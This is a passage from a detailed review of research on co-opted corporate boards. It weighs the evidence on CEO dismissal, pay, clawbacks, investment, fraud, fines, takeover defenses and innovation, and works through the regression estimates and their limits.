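Much of the evidence fits both views. Adams and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Boone and colleagues as support for the bargaining model. It found that boards were less independent where the CEO had served longer or owned more shares. But long service can reflect either ability or an entrenched position. Baker and Gompers, however, found no significant relation between a CEO's tenure and the share of outsiders on the board. Ryan and Wiggins found that a CEO's pay depended less on the share price as the CEO's control over the board increased. They saw this as bargaining, but Bebchuk and Fried would expect the same result.

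Managerial power easily explains why a company's value rises after the death of a director with ties to the CEO, but the bargaining model can explain it too. Shareholders may have accepted that director to keep a good CEO, and they would still gain if the director died and the CEO stayed. The gain should be smaller under the bargaining model, because the CEO could ask for something else instead.

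The order of events is more informative. If CEOs earn weaker boards through good results, those results should come first. If influence alone is enough, boards should also weaken under CEOs with ordinary or poor records. Long-run data can be used to test this, which belongs with the evidence on causation. *Board Dynamics* (Lee, 2014) partly answers the question with an estimated model of boards. Abler CEOs had less independent boards, as Hermalin and Weisbach predicted, but ability alone explained less than half of the variation in board independence.

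Pay practices offer another test. Weisbach, who helped create the bargaining model, reviews three that are hard to explain if boards design pay in shareholders' interests:

- **Pay for luck.** Most stock options rise in value with the whole market, so even a CEO with average results gains in a boom. When the market fell, companies often lowered the price at which executives could buy shares. They never raised it after a general rise.
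- **Incentives that executives can undo.** Many executives sold their shares soon after they were allowed to, or used financial contracts to protect themselves against a fall in the price.
- **Hidden pay.** In 2001, GE and Enron guaranteed executives a 12% annual return on pay they deferred, when one-year Treasury bills yielded about 4%. Benefits like this rarely appeared in press reports of executive pay.

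Weisbach finds hidden pay the most persuasive evidence that CEOs influence their own pay. A board that had struck a good bargain with an able CEO would have no obvious reason to conceal the terms. But this evidence does not separate directors who joined during the CEO's tenure from other directors, so it cannot show that co-option was the source of the influence.

The two views can also both be right. Core, Guay and Thomas, in *Is US CEO Compensation Inefficient*, accept that more powerful CEOs receive more pay, but argue that contracts are often written to account for this power and limit the harm it does. Such a contract could be the best one available to shareholders even though they would prefer a less powerful CEO. Weisbach accepts much of Bebchuk and Fried's description of how companies work, but doubts that regulation can help much, because a CEO's bargaining power arises inside the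 company.

### How much is independence worth?

Celentano (2020), in *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value?*, quantified these ideas through structural estimation. This method builds a mathematical model of how boards and CEOs make decisions and adjusts it until simulated companies resemble real ones. The data covered 2,181 American companies between 1998 and 2014. As in Hermalin and Weisbach's model, the board learns about the CEO's ability, bargains over pay and chooses its own future independence. The CEO dislikes independent directors partly because he or she talks more freely with friendlier ones, an argument Adams and Ferreira developed in 2007.

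The board has only an estimated 5.9% of the bargaining power, so the CEO gets about 94% of the surplus, which is what the two sides gain by staying together. Such a board has little reason to investigate its CEO, because most of the benefit ends up in the CEO's pay.

Celentano then changed one feature at a time and simulated the results:

| Change to the model | Effect on shareholder value |
|---|---|
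| Board and CEO have equal bargaining power | +10.4% |
| Directors bear no personal cost when they fire a CEO | +2.1% |
| At least five of nine directors must be independent | +0.8% |
| At least three of nine must be independent | +0.65% |
| At least one of nine must be independent | +0.2% |
| The board judges the CEO by profits alone | −0.7% |

Equal bargaining power has the largest effect because it changes the board's incentives. Monitoring roughly triples, the dismissal rate doubles and the CEO's career earnings fall by 44%. A quota for independent directors achieves much less because it leaves the CEO with almost all of the surplus. However, a regulator can impose a quota but can't order a board and its CEO to have equal bargaining power, so the 10.4% measures the size of the problem more than the likely benefit of any reform.

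Celentano measures value after subtracting the average profitability of the company's industry, so these percentages are not forecasts of share prices. The model also exaggerates the negative correlation between dismissals and the share of dependent directors, which is −0.063 in the simulated data and −0.024 in the real data.

Celentano's definition of independence is a bigger problem for studying co-option, because it counts directors as dependent once they have served about nine years, even if they meet the stock exchanges' rules. This raises the average share of dependent directors from 28% to 51%. Under this definition, a director who joined ten years ago, five years before the CEO, is dependent but not co-opted, while an outsider who joined under the CEO last year is independent but co-opted. A quota for independent directors in Celentano's model could therefore replace directors who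 predate the CEO with co-opted ones.

*Long-tenured independent directors and firm performance* (2022), a study of 15 years of data on S&P 1500 companies, reports that long-serving independent directors add value, which is evidence against treating long service as a weakness. They added more value at companies that had more CEOs during their time on the board. Long-serving directors at those companies are more likely to have joined before the current CEO.

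## Do co-opted boards fire CEOs less readily and pay them more?

Coles and colleagues found that CEOs with more co-opted boards earned more. When the board was more co-opted, poor share returns raised the chance of a forced exit by less, but forced exits were more common overall after adjusting for other factors. The pay result is simpler and more robust, although it doesn't explain why these CEOs earned more.

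### How the study worked

Coles and colleagues combined records of directors, executive pay, accounts and share prices for their S&P 1500 sample, excluding companies incorporated abroad. They expected that a CEO with a more co-opted board would be less likely to lose the job after poor performance, would earn more, would have less wealth tied to the share price, and would invest more freely.

To study firing, Coles and colleagues had to work out which board made each decision. Co-option drops to 0 when a new CEO arrives, so a figure from after the change would describe the wrong board. They treated the directors on the slate at each annual meeting as the board until the next meeting. If a company met every March, for example, the March 2002 board was responsible for a CEO departure in August 2002, and the March 2001 board for one in February 2002. In a year without a departure, both boards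 had kept the CEO, so they used the average of the two boards' co-option figures.

Companies with highly co-opted boards may differ from others in other respects too. The firing regressions therefore adjust for company size, board size, the share of independent directors, the outside directors' shareholdings, whether the board includes a woman, the CEO's years in office and shareholding, whether the CEO is also the chair, and an index of rules that protect managers from shareholders.

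The regressions also include company fixed effects, so they compare each company with itself in other years. A company that has always paid generously and always had a loyal board therefore can't produce the result. Year fixed effects account for events that affect all companies at once, such as a recession.

But company fixed effects don't hold the CEO constant. Comparing a company's years of high and low co-option often means comparing one CEO with another. An exceptionally able CEO might earn more, stay longer and end up with a more co-opted board.

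### Firing and the share price

Coles and colleagues analyzed forced exits with logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no outcomes that works with odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 2.5% chance means odds of 0.025 ÷ 0.975, or about 0.026. Each variable adds to or subtracts from the logarithm of the odds, which has the same effect as multiplying the odds themselves. With their main estimates filled in, the equation is:

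*Log odds of a forced exit = −2.153 × return + 2.021 × co-option × return + 3.817 × co-option + other terms*

Here "return" is the company's share return over the past year minus the market's return. A value of −0.30 means that the shares did 30 percentage points worse than the market. Two of the terms contain the return, and together they give the slope, which shows how strongly the odds respond to it:

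*Slope = −2.153 + 2.021 × co-option*

The slope is negative because worse returns make a forced exit more likely. As co-option rises, the slope moves toward 0, so poor returns raise the chance of a forced exit by less.

If a company trails the market by 30 percentage points and its board has a co-option of 0, the log odds of a forced exit rise by −2.153 × −0.30, or 0.646. Raising *e* to that power gives 1.91, so the odds nearly double. The table repeats the calculation for an average board and a fully co-opted one. Its last column starts every board at a 2.5% chance of a forced exit to isolate the response to returns.

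| Co-option | Slope | Odds multiplied by | Chance of forced exit rises from 2.5% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.15 | 1.91 | 4.7% |
| 0.47 (average) | −1.20 | 1.43 | 3.5% |
| 1 | −0.13 | 1.04 | 2.6% |

Coles and colleagues calculate that sensitivity to returns falls by almost two-thirds when co-option rises one standard deviation (0.32) above its average. Under the slope formula, the same rise reduces the slope by a little over half. Their figure is larger partly because they measure percentage changes in the probability of a forced exit, while the formula uses odds.

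The estimate of 2.021 is statistically significant but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 3.2. At the lower end, going from no co-option to full co-option would remove about 40% of the response to returns. At the upper end, it would reverse the response.

The share of independent directors had no measurable effect on how strongly forced exits responded to returns. This supports the main argument for measuring co-option, that the usual count of independent directors misses something.

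Using company fixed effects removes most of the sample in this part of the study. A company with no forced exit between 1996 and 2010 drops out because it has no years with a forced exit to compare with years without one. That leaves only 2,152 of nearly 19,000 company-years. Coles and colleagues got very similar results with industry fixed effects, which kept many more companies.

### Why were forced exits more common?

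The equation's third coefficient, 3.817, applies to co-option itself. When a company's return matches the market's, going from no co-option to full co-option multiplies the odds of a forced exit by about 45. A one-standard-deviation rise in co-option multiplies them by 3.4.

Poor returns narrow this gap but don't close it. If a share trails the market by 30 percentage points, the odds are still about 25 times as high with a fully co-opted board as with one that has no co-opted directors. The odds would be equal only if the share trailed by 189 points. Since a share can't lose more than 100%, the market would have to rise by at least 89% in the same year.

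Coles and colleagues reasoned that, at a given level of performance, CEOs with more co-opted boards should be less likely to be fired. These coefficients suggest the opposite, and support only the narrower claim that forced exits depend less on returns when more of the board is co-opted.

Friendly directors can hardly make forced exits 45 times as likely, so the estimate probably reflects something else, possibly timing. CEOs are fired in their last year in office, when co-option is usually at its highest, so if a company is compared only with itself, its firing years will tend to be years of high co-option. The regressions adjust for the CEO's years in office, but only by assuming that each extra year has the same effect on the log odds.

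The results for years in office hint that this matters. In the four regressions that use other measures of co-option, forced exits became more likely the longer a CEO had served. But Dikolli, Mayew and Nanda (2014), in *CEO tenure and the performance-turnover relation*, found in a broad sample of American companies that performance-related dismissal became less likely the longer a CEO had served. The results are similar with industry fixed effects, which counts against the timing explanation if the similarity extends to the coefficient on co-option itself.

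Companies in trouble may also replace directors before they replace the CEO. If an activist investor puts new directors on the board to remove the CEO, those directors would count as co-opted, so measured co-option would rise shortly before the CEO is forced out.

A third possibility is that many of these "forced" exits were nothing of the kind.

### What counts as a firing?

Companies often describe a dismissal as a voluntary departure, so Coles and colleagues classified departures by the CEO's age. They counted every departure before age 60 as forced and every later one as voluntary. By that rule, a forced departure occurred in 2.5% of company-years.

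Other methods give similar totals. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (2021) reports a rate of 2.9% for S&P 1500 companies between 1993 and 2018, based on dismissals that researchers had classified by hand. But methods with similar totals can still classify different departures as firings.

The hand-classified data came from *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018* (Gentry, Harrison and colleagues, 2021). Coders read news reports and company filings about 4,141 departures and classified 870 as dismissals for job performance and 153 as dismissals for personal conduct. When an independent coder repeated 200 of the cases, the results matched 87% of the time, so this method is imperfect too. Gentry and colleagues also compared their data with three datasets from published studies. Any two of the four differed on 10% to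 25% of cases.

An age cutoff of 60 would misclassify two of their examples. Ray Irani stepped down as chief executive of Occidental Petroleum at 75, after large investors had called for change, and Gentry and colleagues consider this a negotiated dismissal. Julian Day left the top job at Sears voluntarily at 52, when the company was doing well, and stayed on its board for another 17 months.

Mistakes like the one about Irani do little harm to the co-option result. Suppose, with invented numbers, a bad year doubles the chance of a real dismissal from 1% to 2%. If the age rule misses half of all dismissals, the measured chance still doubles, from 0.5% to 1%.

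Mistakes like the one about Day are more serious. Suppose that another 1% of CEOs leave by choice before 60, in good years and bad. The recorded firing rate then rises from 2% to 3% in a bad year, or by half. If 4% leave by choice, it rises from 5% to 6%, or by a fifth. The board responds to the bad year in the same way each time, but its response looks weaker the more voluntary departures the rule counts as firings.

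If CEOs with more co-opted boards are also more likely to leave by choice before 60, the age rule could produce both odd-looking results, more forced exits overall and a weaker link between those exits and returns. This is plausible because someone who has run a company for twelve years is probably readier to retire at 58 than someone who took over last year. The regressions adjust for years in office but not for age.

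Researchers could check this by rerunning the regressions with Gentry and colleagues' database, which is free to download. No well-known study has done this, so it is still unclear how much of the result depends on the age rule.

Later studies of co-option agree more on how boards respond to performance than on how often they fire CEOs. Nguyen, Vu and Yin (2021), in *The bright side of co‐opted boards*, found that both pay and CEO departures were less sensitive to performance at companies with more co-opted independent directors. They regard this as useful protection for managers who take risks on innovation. Hasan and Miah cite a 2019 study by Chen and colleagues in which co-opted directors made dismissal less likely, whereas estimates by Coles and colleagues imply that forced exits were more likely.

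### Co-option or time in office?

The weaker response to returns might come from the CEO's time in office instead. Dikolli and colleagues point out that performance-related dismissals could fall over time either because the board has learned how able its CEO is or because the company has weak governance.

Coles and colleagues tried to separate co-option from the CEO's tenure with residual co-option, the part of co-option that a CEO's years in office don't predict. For firing, the coefficient fell from 2.021 to 1.558 and was significant only at the 10% level. It was no longer significant (*p* = 0.195) when they also let other features of governance change how firing responds to returns. The tenure-weighted version of residual co-option held up much better, with a coefficient of 2.250. But when they dropped co-option and used only the CEO's years in office, they found a similar weakening of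 the response to returns.

Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, avoid having to label departures as forced or voluntary. They assume that when a company is doing very well, its CEO leaves for reasons unrelated to performance, such as retirement. They count any extra departures at companies with worse results as "performance-induced", whether the board fired the CEO or the CEO chose to go.

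By this method, poor performance caused between 38% and 55% of all CEO departures, about twice the share that earlier studies had classified as forced. These included many departures that had been considered voluntary. Under a widely used classification, 6.8% of CEOs at the best-performing 5% of companies left "voluntarily" each year, compared with 13.7% at the worst-performing 5%.

The method also changes how secure long-serving CEOs appear to be:

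| CEO's time in office | Departures classified as forced, per year | Performance-induced departures, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| Years 7–8 | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Year 17 or later | 1.0% | 5.3% |

The forced rate falls by more than three-quarters, while the performance-induced rate falls by only about a quarter. Jenter and Lewellen attribute much of the difference to the classification rules, which usually count departures near retirement age as voluntary. They also find that boards respond to new results almost as strongly in a CEO's tenth year as in the early years.

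That is hard to reconcile with a large effect of co-option. In the study by Coles and colleagues, the average CEO had served about eight years and nearly half the board was co-opted. At that level, their slope is 44% flatter than with no co-option. If co-option weakened boards' response that much, the response should fade noticeably during a CEO's first ten years.

The comparison is indirect because two CEOs with the same time in office can have very different boards. Performance-induced departures also include CEOs who resigned without pressure from directors. A CEO embarrassed by poor results might leave even though a co-opted board is slow to act.

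### Pay

The pay regressions use total annual pay, including salary, bonus and the value of new shares and options. It averaged $4.9 million, with a median of $2.9 million. Coles and colleagues left out years in which the CEO changed, because pay may cover only part of the year, and CEOs in their first year, because they may get a signing bonus. That left 12,036 company-years. They adjusted for company size, share returns, profitability, and features of the board and the CEO.

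Going from no co-option to full co-option is associated with about 25% higher CEO pay, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 40%. The regression uses the logarithm of pay, and the coefficient on co-option was 0.223 (*e*^0.223 = 1.25).

Few boards go from having no co-opted directors to having only co-opted directors. An increase of one standard deviation in co-option is associated with about 7% more CEO pay, or $345,380 a year for a CEO on average pay. One more co-opted director on a board of ten is associated with about 2.3% more, or roughly $110,000 a year.

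The CEO's time in office does not explain this result. The coefficient is almost the same, at 0.227, with residual co-option, and Coles and colleagues found no effect on pay when they used only the CEO's years in office.

Tenure-weighted co-option predicted pay less well than a simple count, with a coefficient of 0.133 that was significant only at the 10% level. The weighting assumes that co-opted directors gain influence the longer they serve. If they did, the weighted measure should have predicted pay better. The number of directors who joined under the CEO seems to matter more for pay than how long ago they joined.

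Boards with more independent directors did not pay their CEOs less. In two of the four versions of the regression they paid slightly more.

As Coles and colleagues note, Core, Holthausen and Larcker (1999) found a similar pattern in older data. Across 495 company-years between 1982 and 1984, CEOs earned more where new outside directors made up a larger share of the board. These data predate the exchanges' 2002 rules, so the rules cannot fully explain the link between pay and new directors.

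### Does the extra pay compensate for risk?

A CEO whose wealth depends heavily on the share price bears more risk and may reasonably ask for more pay in return. The higher pay at co-opted boards could therefore be justified if they tied their CEOs' wealth more closely to the share price than other boards do.

Coles and colleagues tested this with pay-performance sensitivity, measured as the change in a CEO's wealth when the share price moves by 1%. It averaged $789,000, with a median of $250,000. Going from no co-option to full co-option was associated with a sensitivity about $296,000 lower, or 38% of the average, but the estimate narrowly missed significance at the 10% level (*p* = 0.107). With the tenure-weighted measures, the decrease was significant at that level. Hasan and Miah therefore overstate the result when they write that the study showed lower sensitivity at companies with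 more co-opted directors.

CEOs whose boards were more co-opted earned more, but did not have more of their wealth tied to the share price. The argument about risk requires only that this sensitivity did not rise.

However, the test measures all the company shares and options a CEO owns, including those acquired years earlier, so it provides little evidence of what the current board decided. A few CEOs with very large holdings also raise the average to three times the median, which makes any effect of the board harder to detect.

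CEOs bear other risks too, and the pay regressions adjust for a company's size and results but not for how volatile its business is. If forced exits are more common under co-opted boards, as the firing estimates imply, these CEOs could also ask for more pay to cover the risk of losing the job. Anyone who accepts the firing estimates in full therefore can't easily treat all of the extra pay as a sign of weak monitoring.

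### Independent directors who joined under the CEO

Insiders and directors with business ties to the company might account for all of these results. Coles and colleagues therefore split co-opted directors into independent and non-independent groups. They also ran the regressions with non-co-opted independence, the share of board members who were independent and joined before the CEO took office.

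The table gives the estimates for going from a board with no co-opted directors to one made up entirely of them. A positive number in the first column means forced CEO exits responded less to returns.

| Group of directors | Response of forced exits to returns | Log of pay | Change in CEO wealth per 1% move in share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-opted, independent | 3.138 | 0.262 | −$500,000 |
| Co-opted, not independent | 2.306 | 0.130 (not significant) | +$351,000 (not significant) |
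| Independent, joined before the CEO | −2.899 | −0.210 | +$359,000 (significant at 10%) |

Among co-opted directors, independence made little difference to firing. Both independent directors and insiders were associated with CEO firings that depended less on returns. For pay, only the independent group had a clear effect. Co-opted insiders held only 12% of seats on average, about one on a typical board, so the estimate for them is too imprecise to show whether they restrain pay more than co-opted independent directors do.

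By contrast, independent directors who predated the CEO were associated with lower CEO pay, somewhat more CEO wealth tied to the share price, and CEO turnover that responded more strongly to stock returns. Coles and colleagues conclude that these directors are the effective monitors.

The estimates for independent directors who joined before and after the CEO took office are not entirely separate findings, because the regression for co-opted independent directors also adjusts for the total share of independent directors. With that total fixed, each additional independent director who joined under the CEO means one fewer who was there before. The two estimates are therefore nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, and they can't show whether newer directors are lenient, earlier ones are strict, or both.

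In either case, two boards with the same number of independent directors can differ in how they treat their CEO.

### Bonuses and clawbacks

A board can also favor its CEO through the terms of a pay contract. Suppose a bonus depends equally on profits and the share price, and the CEO scores 120 on profits and 80 on the share price, for an average of 100. If the board then increases the weight on profits to 80%, the score rises to 112, although the company has done no better.

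According to Coles and colleagues, Morse, Nanda and Seru (2011) found that powerful CEOs got their contracts changed to put more weight on whichever measures had turned out better. Their signs of power were a larger share of directors appointed during the CEO's term, an insider-dominated board, and a CEO who was also chair and president. Because co-option, the first of these, was only one part of their measure, the result gives some support for its role but doesn't show how much it contributed.

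Chief financial officers (CFOs) may also matter, because they oversee the profit figures on which many bonuses depend. *Chief Financial Officer Co-option and Chief Executive Officer Compensation* extends the idea of co-option from directors to CFOs.

A clawback provision lets a company take back executives' pay, typically after it has had to correct its accounts. Huang, Lim and Ng (2019), in *Not clawing the hand that feeds you*, studied 2,900 company-years from 2007 to 2013, when these provisions were voluntary. They compared each company with itself over time and found that it was less likely to adopt a clawback when more of its board was co-opted.

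The result could have gone the other way, because directors worry about their reputations and some might have welcomed a clawback to show their independence. Two further patterns suggest that directors were sparing the CEO. The link was stronger when at least one co-opted director sat on the compensation committee, which sets executive pay. It was also stronger at companies that had corrected their accounts before, which were more likely to have grounds to use the clawback.

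However, the sample includes only companies that adopted a clawback during those years, and none of them later dropped it. The finding is therefore about when companies adopted one. A board may find it easiest to add a clawback while negotiating with a new CEO, when co-option is 0. That could explain the main result even if directors felt no loyalty to the CEO, though it doesn't easily explain why earlier accounting corrections made a difference.

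The money at stake was also small. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Babenko and colleagues of 242 companies that corrected their accounts after adopting a clawback. Only three of them recovered any pay.

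## What else changes under a co-opted board?

A board that is lenient with its CEO over pay and dismissal might also approve spending it should question, overlook problems in the accounts or help to keep hostile bidders away. Researchers have tested whether co-option is linked to these and many other outcomes, and most of the results look bad for shareholders. The main exceptions are in research and patents, where a CEO who feels safe in the job may find it easier to plan for the long term.

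### Investment and acquisitions

CEOs often want a bigger company than shareholders do, because pay and prestige tend to rise with size. Coles and colleagues tested whether co-opted boards allow more capital expenditure (spending on things like buildings and machinery). Across 16,041 company-years, a one-standard-deviation rise in co-option was associated with capital expenditure about 3% above its average. Fully co-opted boards were associated with 10% more capital expenditure than boards with no co-opted directors, or roughly half a cent more a year for each dollar of the company's assets.

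This result depends on comparing each company with itself over time. A given company tends to invest more in the years when more of its board is co-opted. When Coles and colleagues instead compared companies with others in the same industry, co-option had no significant effect, so companies with highly co-opted boards don't clearly invest more than their competitors.

Those are mostly the later years of a CEO's term, when investment is higher anyway. *CEO Investment Cycles* (Pan, Wang and Weisbach, 2016) describes how companies sell or close more operations under a new CEO and invest more as the CEO's term goes on. An earlier version (2013) covers 5,420 CEOs who took office at 2,991 American companies between 1980 and 2009. It measures the investment rate as capital expenditure plus acquisitions, divided by the value of the company's existing property and equipment. This rate was 6 to 8 percentage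 points higher after a CEO's first three years than during them, a large difference given the median rate of 24%.

New CEOs mainly got rid of divisions that their predecessors had set up and that ranked in the bottom tenth for profitability. They were 23% less likely to do so in their first three years if the old CEO stayed on as chair. In this half of the cycle, new CEOs seem to be correcting old mistakes, and co-option does not explain it.

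Pan and colleagues think co-option does explain the later rise in investment. They used the same measure as Coles and colleagues, under the name "% of New Directors". When they added it to their regressions, the difference in investment between a CEO's early and later years disappeared. Co-option was also linked about four times as strongly to acquisitions as to capital expenditure. Boards usually examine acquisitions more closely than routine spending, so a friendlier board should make more difference there.

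The acquisitions also got worse. The market reacted negatively to 39% of the deals announced in a CEO's first three years, compared with 58% of those announced later. After adjusting for features of the deal and the company, the average reaction was 0.2 percentage points better in the early years. That gap is small, but deals shouldn't get worse if long-serving CEOs invested more because they had become better at the job, or because only CEOs with good prospects last that long. Reactions were also worse where more of the directors had joined under the CEO.

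The weakest point is that co-option is hard to separate from the CEO's time in office. In Pan and colleagues' analysis, fixed differences between companies and the CEO's years in office together accounted for 78% of the variation in co-option. They therefore also looked at seats that opened when directors reached retirement age, an approach they took from Fracassi and Tate, and the results held. But the number of directors who have retired under a CEO can only grow while that CEO stays, so it could still reflect other effects of a long tenure. Co-option also did not explain why employment grows faster later in a CEO's term, which Pan and colleagues call puzzling.

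### Accounts, fraud and fines

The audit committee is the group of directors that oversees a company's accounts and outside auditor. Cassell, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *The Monitoring Effectiveness of Co-opted Audit Committees*, measured co-option within this committee alone. Companies with more co-opted audit committees were more likely to misstate their accounts.

These companies also had larger discretionary accruals. Accruals are accounting entries for income or costs that arise before or after the cash changes hands, such as an expected loss on customers' unpaid bills. Researchers estimate how large accruals should be, given the company's business, and treat the rest, the discretionary part, as a sign that managers may be adjusting profits. The misstatements are firmer evidence, since an honest company with an unusual business can also have accruals that the estimate doesn't explain.

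The 2002 reforms required every member of the audit committee to be independent. Formal independence therefore can't explain why some committees under those rules do worse than others, but co-option might. Hasan and Miah note that the link between co-option and poor reporting was weaker when the committee's chair knew accounting. Researchers have only recently begun to study whether co-opted boards also allow more accounts that are accurate but too hard to read to be of much use to shareholders.

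#### Fraud

Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, found that fraud was more common, and harder to detect, where the CEO had more influence over appointments. Their data covered 2,736 American companies from 1996 to 2006, according to Long's (2015) *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud (Digest Summary)*. Companies whose directors had all joined under the CEO had 19% more fraud than companies where none had, and their frauds were 14% less likely to come to light. The figures were similar (20% and 12%) for the four top executives below the CEO. CEOs with more of their own appointees were also more likely to keep their jobs after a fraud came out.

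Ties through old schools, clubs or earlier jobs made little difference. That fits the idea that directors feel indebted for their seats, or want to keep them, better than the idea that CEOs benefit from having friends on the board.

In an earlier account, *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds* (2014), Khanna and colleagues reported that an independent audit committee was the only standard safeguard that reduced the effect. Evidence from Cassell and colleagues suggests that this safeguard may weaken as the committee fills with directors who joined under the CEO.

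Fraud records include only the cases that someone caught, so a statistical model has to estimate the rest. If the 19% increase and 14% decrease are relative changes, fully co-opted boards would have only about 2% more detected frauds than boards with no co-opted directors (1.19 × 0.86 ≈ 1.02). Nearly all of the estimated effect would then come from frauds that nobody observed. Long adds that the large accounting frauds in the data began before the reforms of 2002, so the results may not apply to companies today.

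#### Fines

In *Fiduciary duty or loyalty?*, Zaman, Atawnah and colleagues (2021) studied a wider range of wrongdoing. They examined fines of at least $5,000 for offenses such as pollution, unsafe workplaces and price-fixing, across 5,571 company-years at 696 American companies between 2001 and 2015. They report that a one-standard-deviation rise in co-option leads to 4.3% more misconduct, or $323,000 in extra fines.

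Zaman and colleagues used the logarithm of fines, which rose by 0.26, and the 4.3% is that rise as a share of the average logarithm, not of the average fine in dollars. A rise of 0.26 in a logarithm would normally mean about 30% more in fines, but that reading isn't safe here because at least a quarter of the company-years had no fine. On this scale, going from no fine to a $5,000 fine counts for as much as going from $5,000 to $25 million, so the estimate may mostly reflect small fines. When Zaman and colleagues counted fines instead of adding up the dollars, the same rise in co-option went with only about 2% or 3% more fines.

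Unlike Coles and colleagues, they compared companies with others in the same industry, so companies that habitually break rules and also tend to keep their CEOs for a long time could produce the same pattern.

They also studied what happened when a CEO died suddenly. They identified 42 cases but used only the 17 after which co-option fell, and matched those companies with similar ones where it had not fallen. Fines at the 17 companies fell relative to fines at the matched companies, as expected if co-option causes misconduct. But about four-fifths of the gap came from a rise in fines at the matched companies, which is hard to attribute to board changes at the other 17.

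The link between co-option and fines was significant only at companies with poor attendance at board meetings. Zaman and colleagues take this to mean that co-opted directors skip meetings. But their test doesn't show which directors were absent, and those appointed before the CEO took office may have missed just as many meetings.

Executives can also profit from a lenient board. Hasan and Miah describe a 2021 study by Rahman and colleagues in which insiders at companies with more co-opted directors made larger profits from trading their own company's shares. Those companies were also less likely to restrict such trading. The pattern was strongest where large institutional investors were not monitoring the company.

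### Takeover defenses, cash and loans

If a board doesn't replace a poor CEO, a hostile bidder might buy the company and do it instead. Anti-takeover provisions make that harder. Examples include a staggered board and a "poison pill", which lets other shareholders buy new shares at a discount if a bidder's stake passes a set level.

Miah, Hasan and Mollah (2025), in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, analyzed 5,585 company-years between 2012 and 2022 and found more anti-takeover provisions at companies with more co-opted directors. The link was stronger at companies where executives earned more than their industry's average and at companies that were doing badly, whose shareholders might most want a takeover.

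The size of the effect is unclear because Miah and colleagues report two figures that are hard to reconcile. The first is that companies with co-opted boards had 0.8% more provisions than companies without them, which is a trivial difference. The second is that a 1% increase in the share of co-opted directors goes with a 1.4% increase in their index of provisions. Even if that 1% means one percentage point, one more co-opted director on a board of ten would raise the index by 14%.

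The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Takeover defenses help a CEO stay in office, and co-option rises with every year the CEO stays, so the defenses could come first. A 2021 study by S. M. Lee and colleagues, which Hasan and Miah summarize, found *fewer* anti-takeover provisions at companies with co-opted boards. Lee and colleagues suggest that a CEO with a friendly board has less need for other protection.

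Cash also protects a CEO, because a company with plenty of it rarely has to ask lenders or shareholders for money and explain what the money is for. Jiraporn and Lee (2018), in *Do Co-Opted Directors Influence Dividend Policy?*, found that companies with more co-opted directors paid lower dividends. Zaman and colleagues note that these companies also kept more cash. A CEO might be saving for a long research program or for an acquisition that shareholders wouldn't like. According to Hasan and Miah, Harris and Nguyen (2022) found that at companies with large cash holdings, more co-option was associated with slower growth in market share, which is one piece of evidence for the less favorable explanation.

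Lenders seem wary of co-opted boards. Company loans usually come with covenants, which are conditions such as a limit on further borrowing. Zaman and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Lim and colleagues in which a one-standard-deviation rise in co-option was associated with 3.4% more covenant restrictions. This is useful evidence because lenders have their own money at risk, but the difference is small, and lenders may be reacting to something else about these companies.

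By contrast, Hasan and Miah report that Bhuiyan and colleagues (2022) found a lower cost of equity capital, the return that investors demand for holding a company's shares, where more directors were co-opted in Australia. The two results can both be true because, if a co-opted board lets its CEO take more risks, shareholders gain when the risks pay off, while lenders get only their interest.

### Research and patents

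The best evidence in favor of co-opted boards comes from research on innovation. Nguyen and colleagues found that companies with more co-opted directors were more innovative, as measured by their patents and how often later patents cited them. The effect came mainly from co-opted independent directors. Coles and colleagues found that this same group was associated with higher CEO pay and with CEO firing that depended less on returns.

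Hasan and Miah's review cites two studies of research spending. Chintrakarn and colleagues (2016) found that companies whose boards were more co-opted spent more on research and development. That spending may produce nothing, however, and Harris and colleagues (2019) concluded that co-opted directors led companies to put too much money into inefficient research. Patents and citations are better measures than spending because they count results, although a much-cited patent doesn't necessarily earn its owner anything.

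One argument for co-opted boards is that a CEO who fears dismissal will avoid projects that look bad at first. Suppose a company can choose between a safe project that will earn $20 million and a research project with a 30% chance of earning $100 million and a 70% chance of earning nothing. The research project is worth $30 million on average, so shareholders who own stock in many companies should prefer it. But it will lose money for several years before anyone knows whether it has worked. A CEO whose board fires people after one bad year will choose the safe project, while a CEO with a more forgiving board can choose the research project with less fear of dismissal.

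A forgiving board also protects a CEO who makes bad choices. Suppose the CEO would rather buy a glamorous company, and the purchase has a 10% chance of earning $100 million. It is worth $10 million on average, half as much as the safe project. If the purchase goes badly, the board keeps the CEO, just as it would during the lean years of the research project. A researcher who looks only at returns and dismissals can't tell the two cases apart, because in both the CEO kept the job after a year of poor returns.

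### Lax or patient?

This ambiguity affects how to interpret the main result on firing. Coles and colleagues see the weak link between returns and forced CEO exits as a sign of poor monitoring, while Nguyen and colleagues see a similar link as a sign of patience.

To encourage innovation, a board has to reward managers for long-term success as well as tolerate risk, a point for which Hasan and Miah cite Ederer and Manso (2013). Co-opted boards seem to tolerate risk, but there is less sign that they reward long-term success, since their CEOs did not have more wealth tied to the share price.

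The firing regressions use a single year of returns. Adding longer periods would help show whether co-opted boards are patient or lax. A patient board should overlook one bad year but act after several, whereas a lax board would overlook those too. If co-option weakened the response to one-year returns but not to, say, four-year returns, patience would be the better explanation.

For now, the best guide to whether co-opted boards are lax or patient is what CEOs do with their freedom. The falling quality of acquisitions suggests lax monitoring, and the patents suggest patience. A board could well be both lax and patient, since research projects and takeovers are different decisions and some companies depend on research far more than others. A forgiving board may do more good than harm at a drug company, where a product can take ten years to develop, but that is harder to argue for a supermarket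 chain.

### How the results divide

Hasan and Miah conclude that most studies find co-opted boards reduce a company's value, while a few find benefits. Their list of 30 articles supports this, but not all of them bear on the question. The table sorts the articles by the main finding Hasan and Miah give for each.

| Type of finding | Articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 14 | Misstatements, fines, default risk, a higher risk of share-price crashes |
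| Beneficial | 3 | More research spending, lower risk during the 2008 financial crisis |
| Unclear | 5 | More debt, more volatile share prices |
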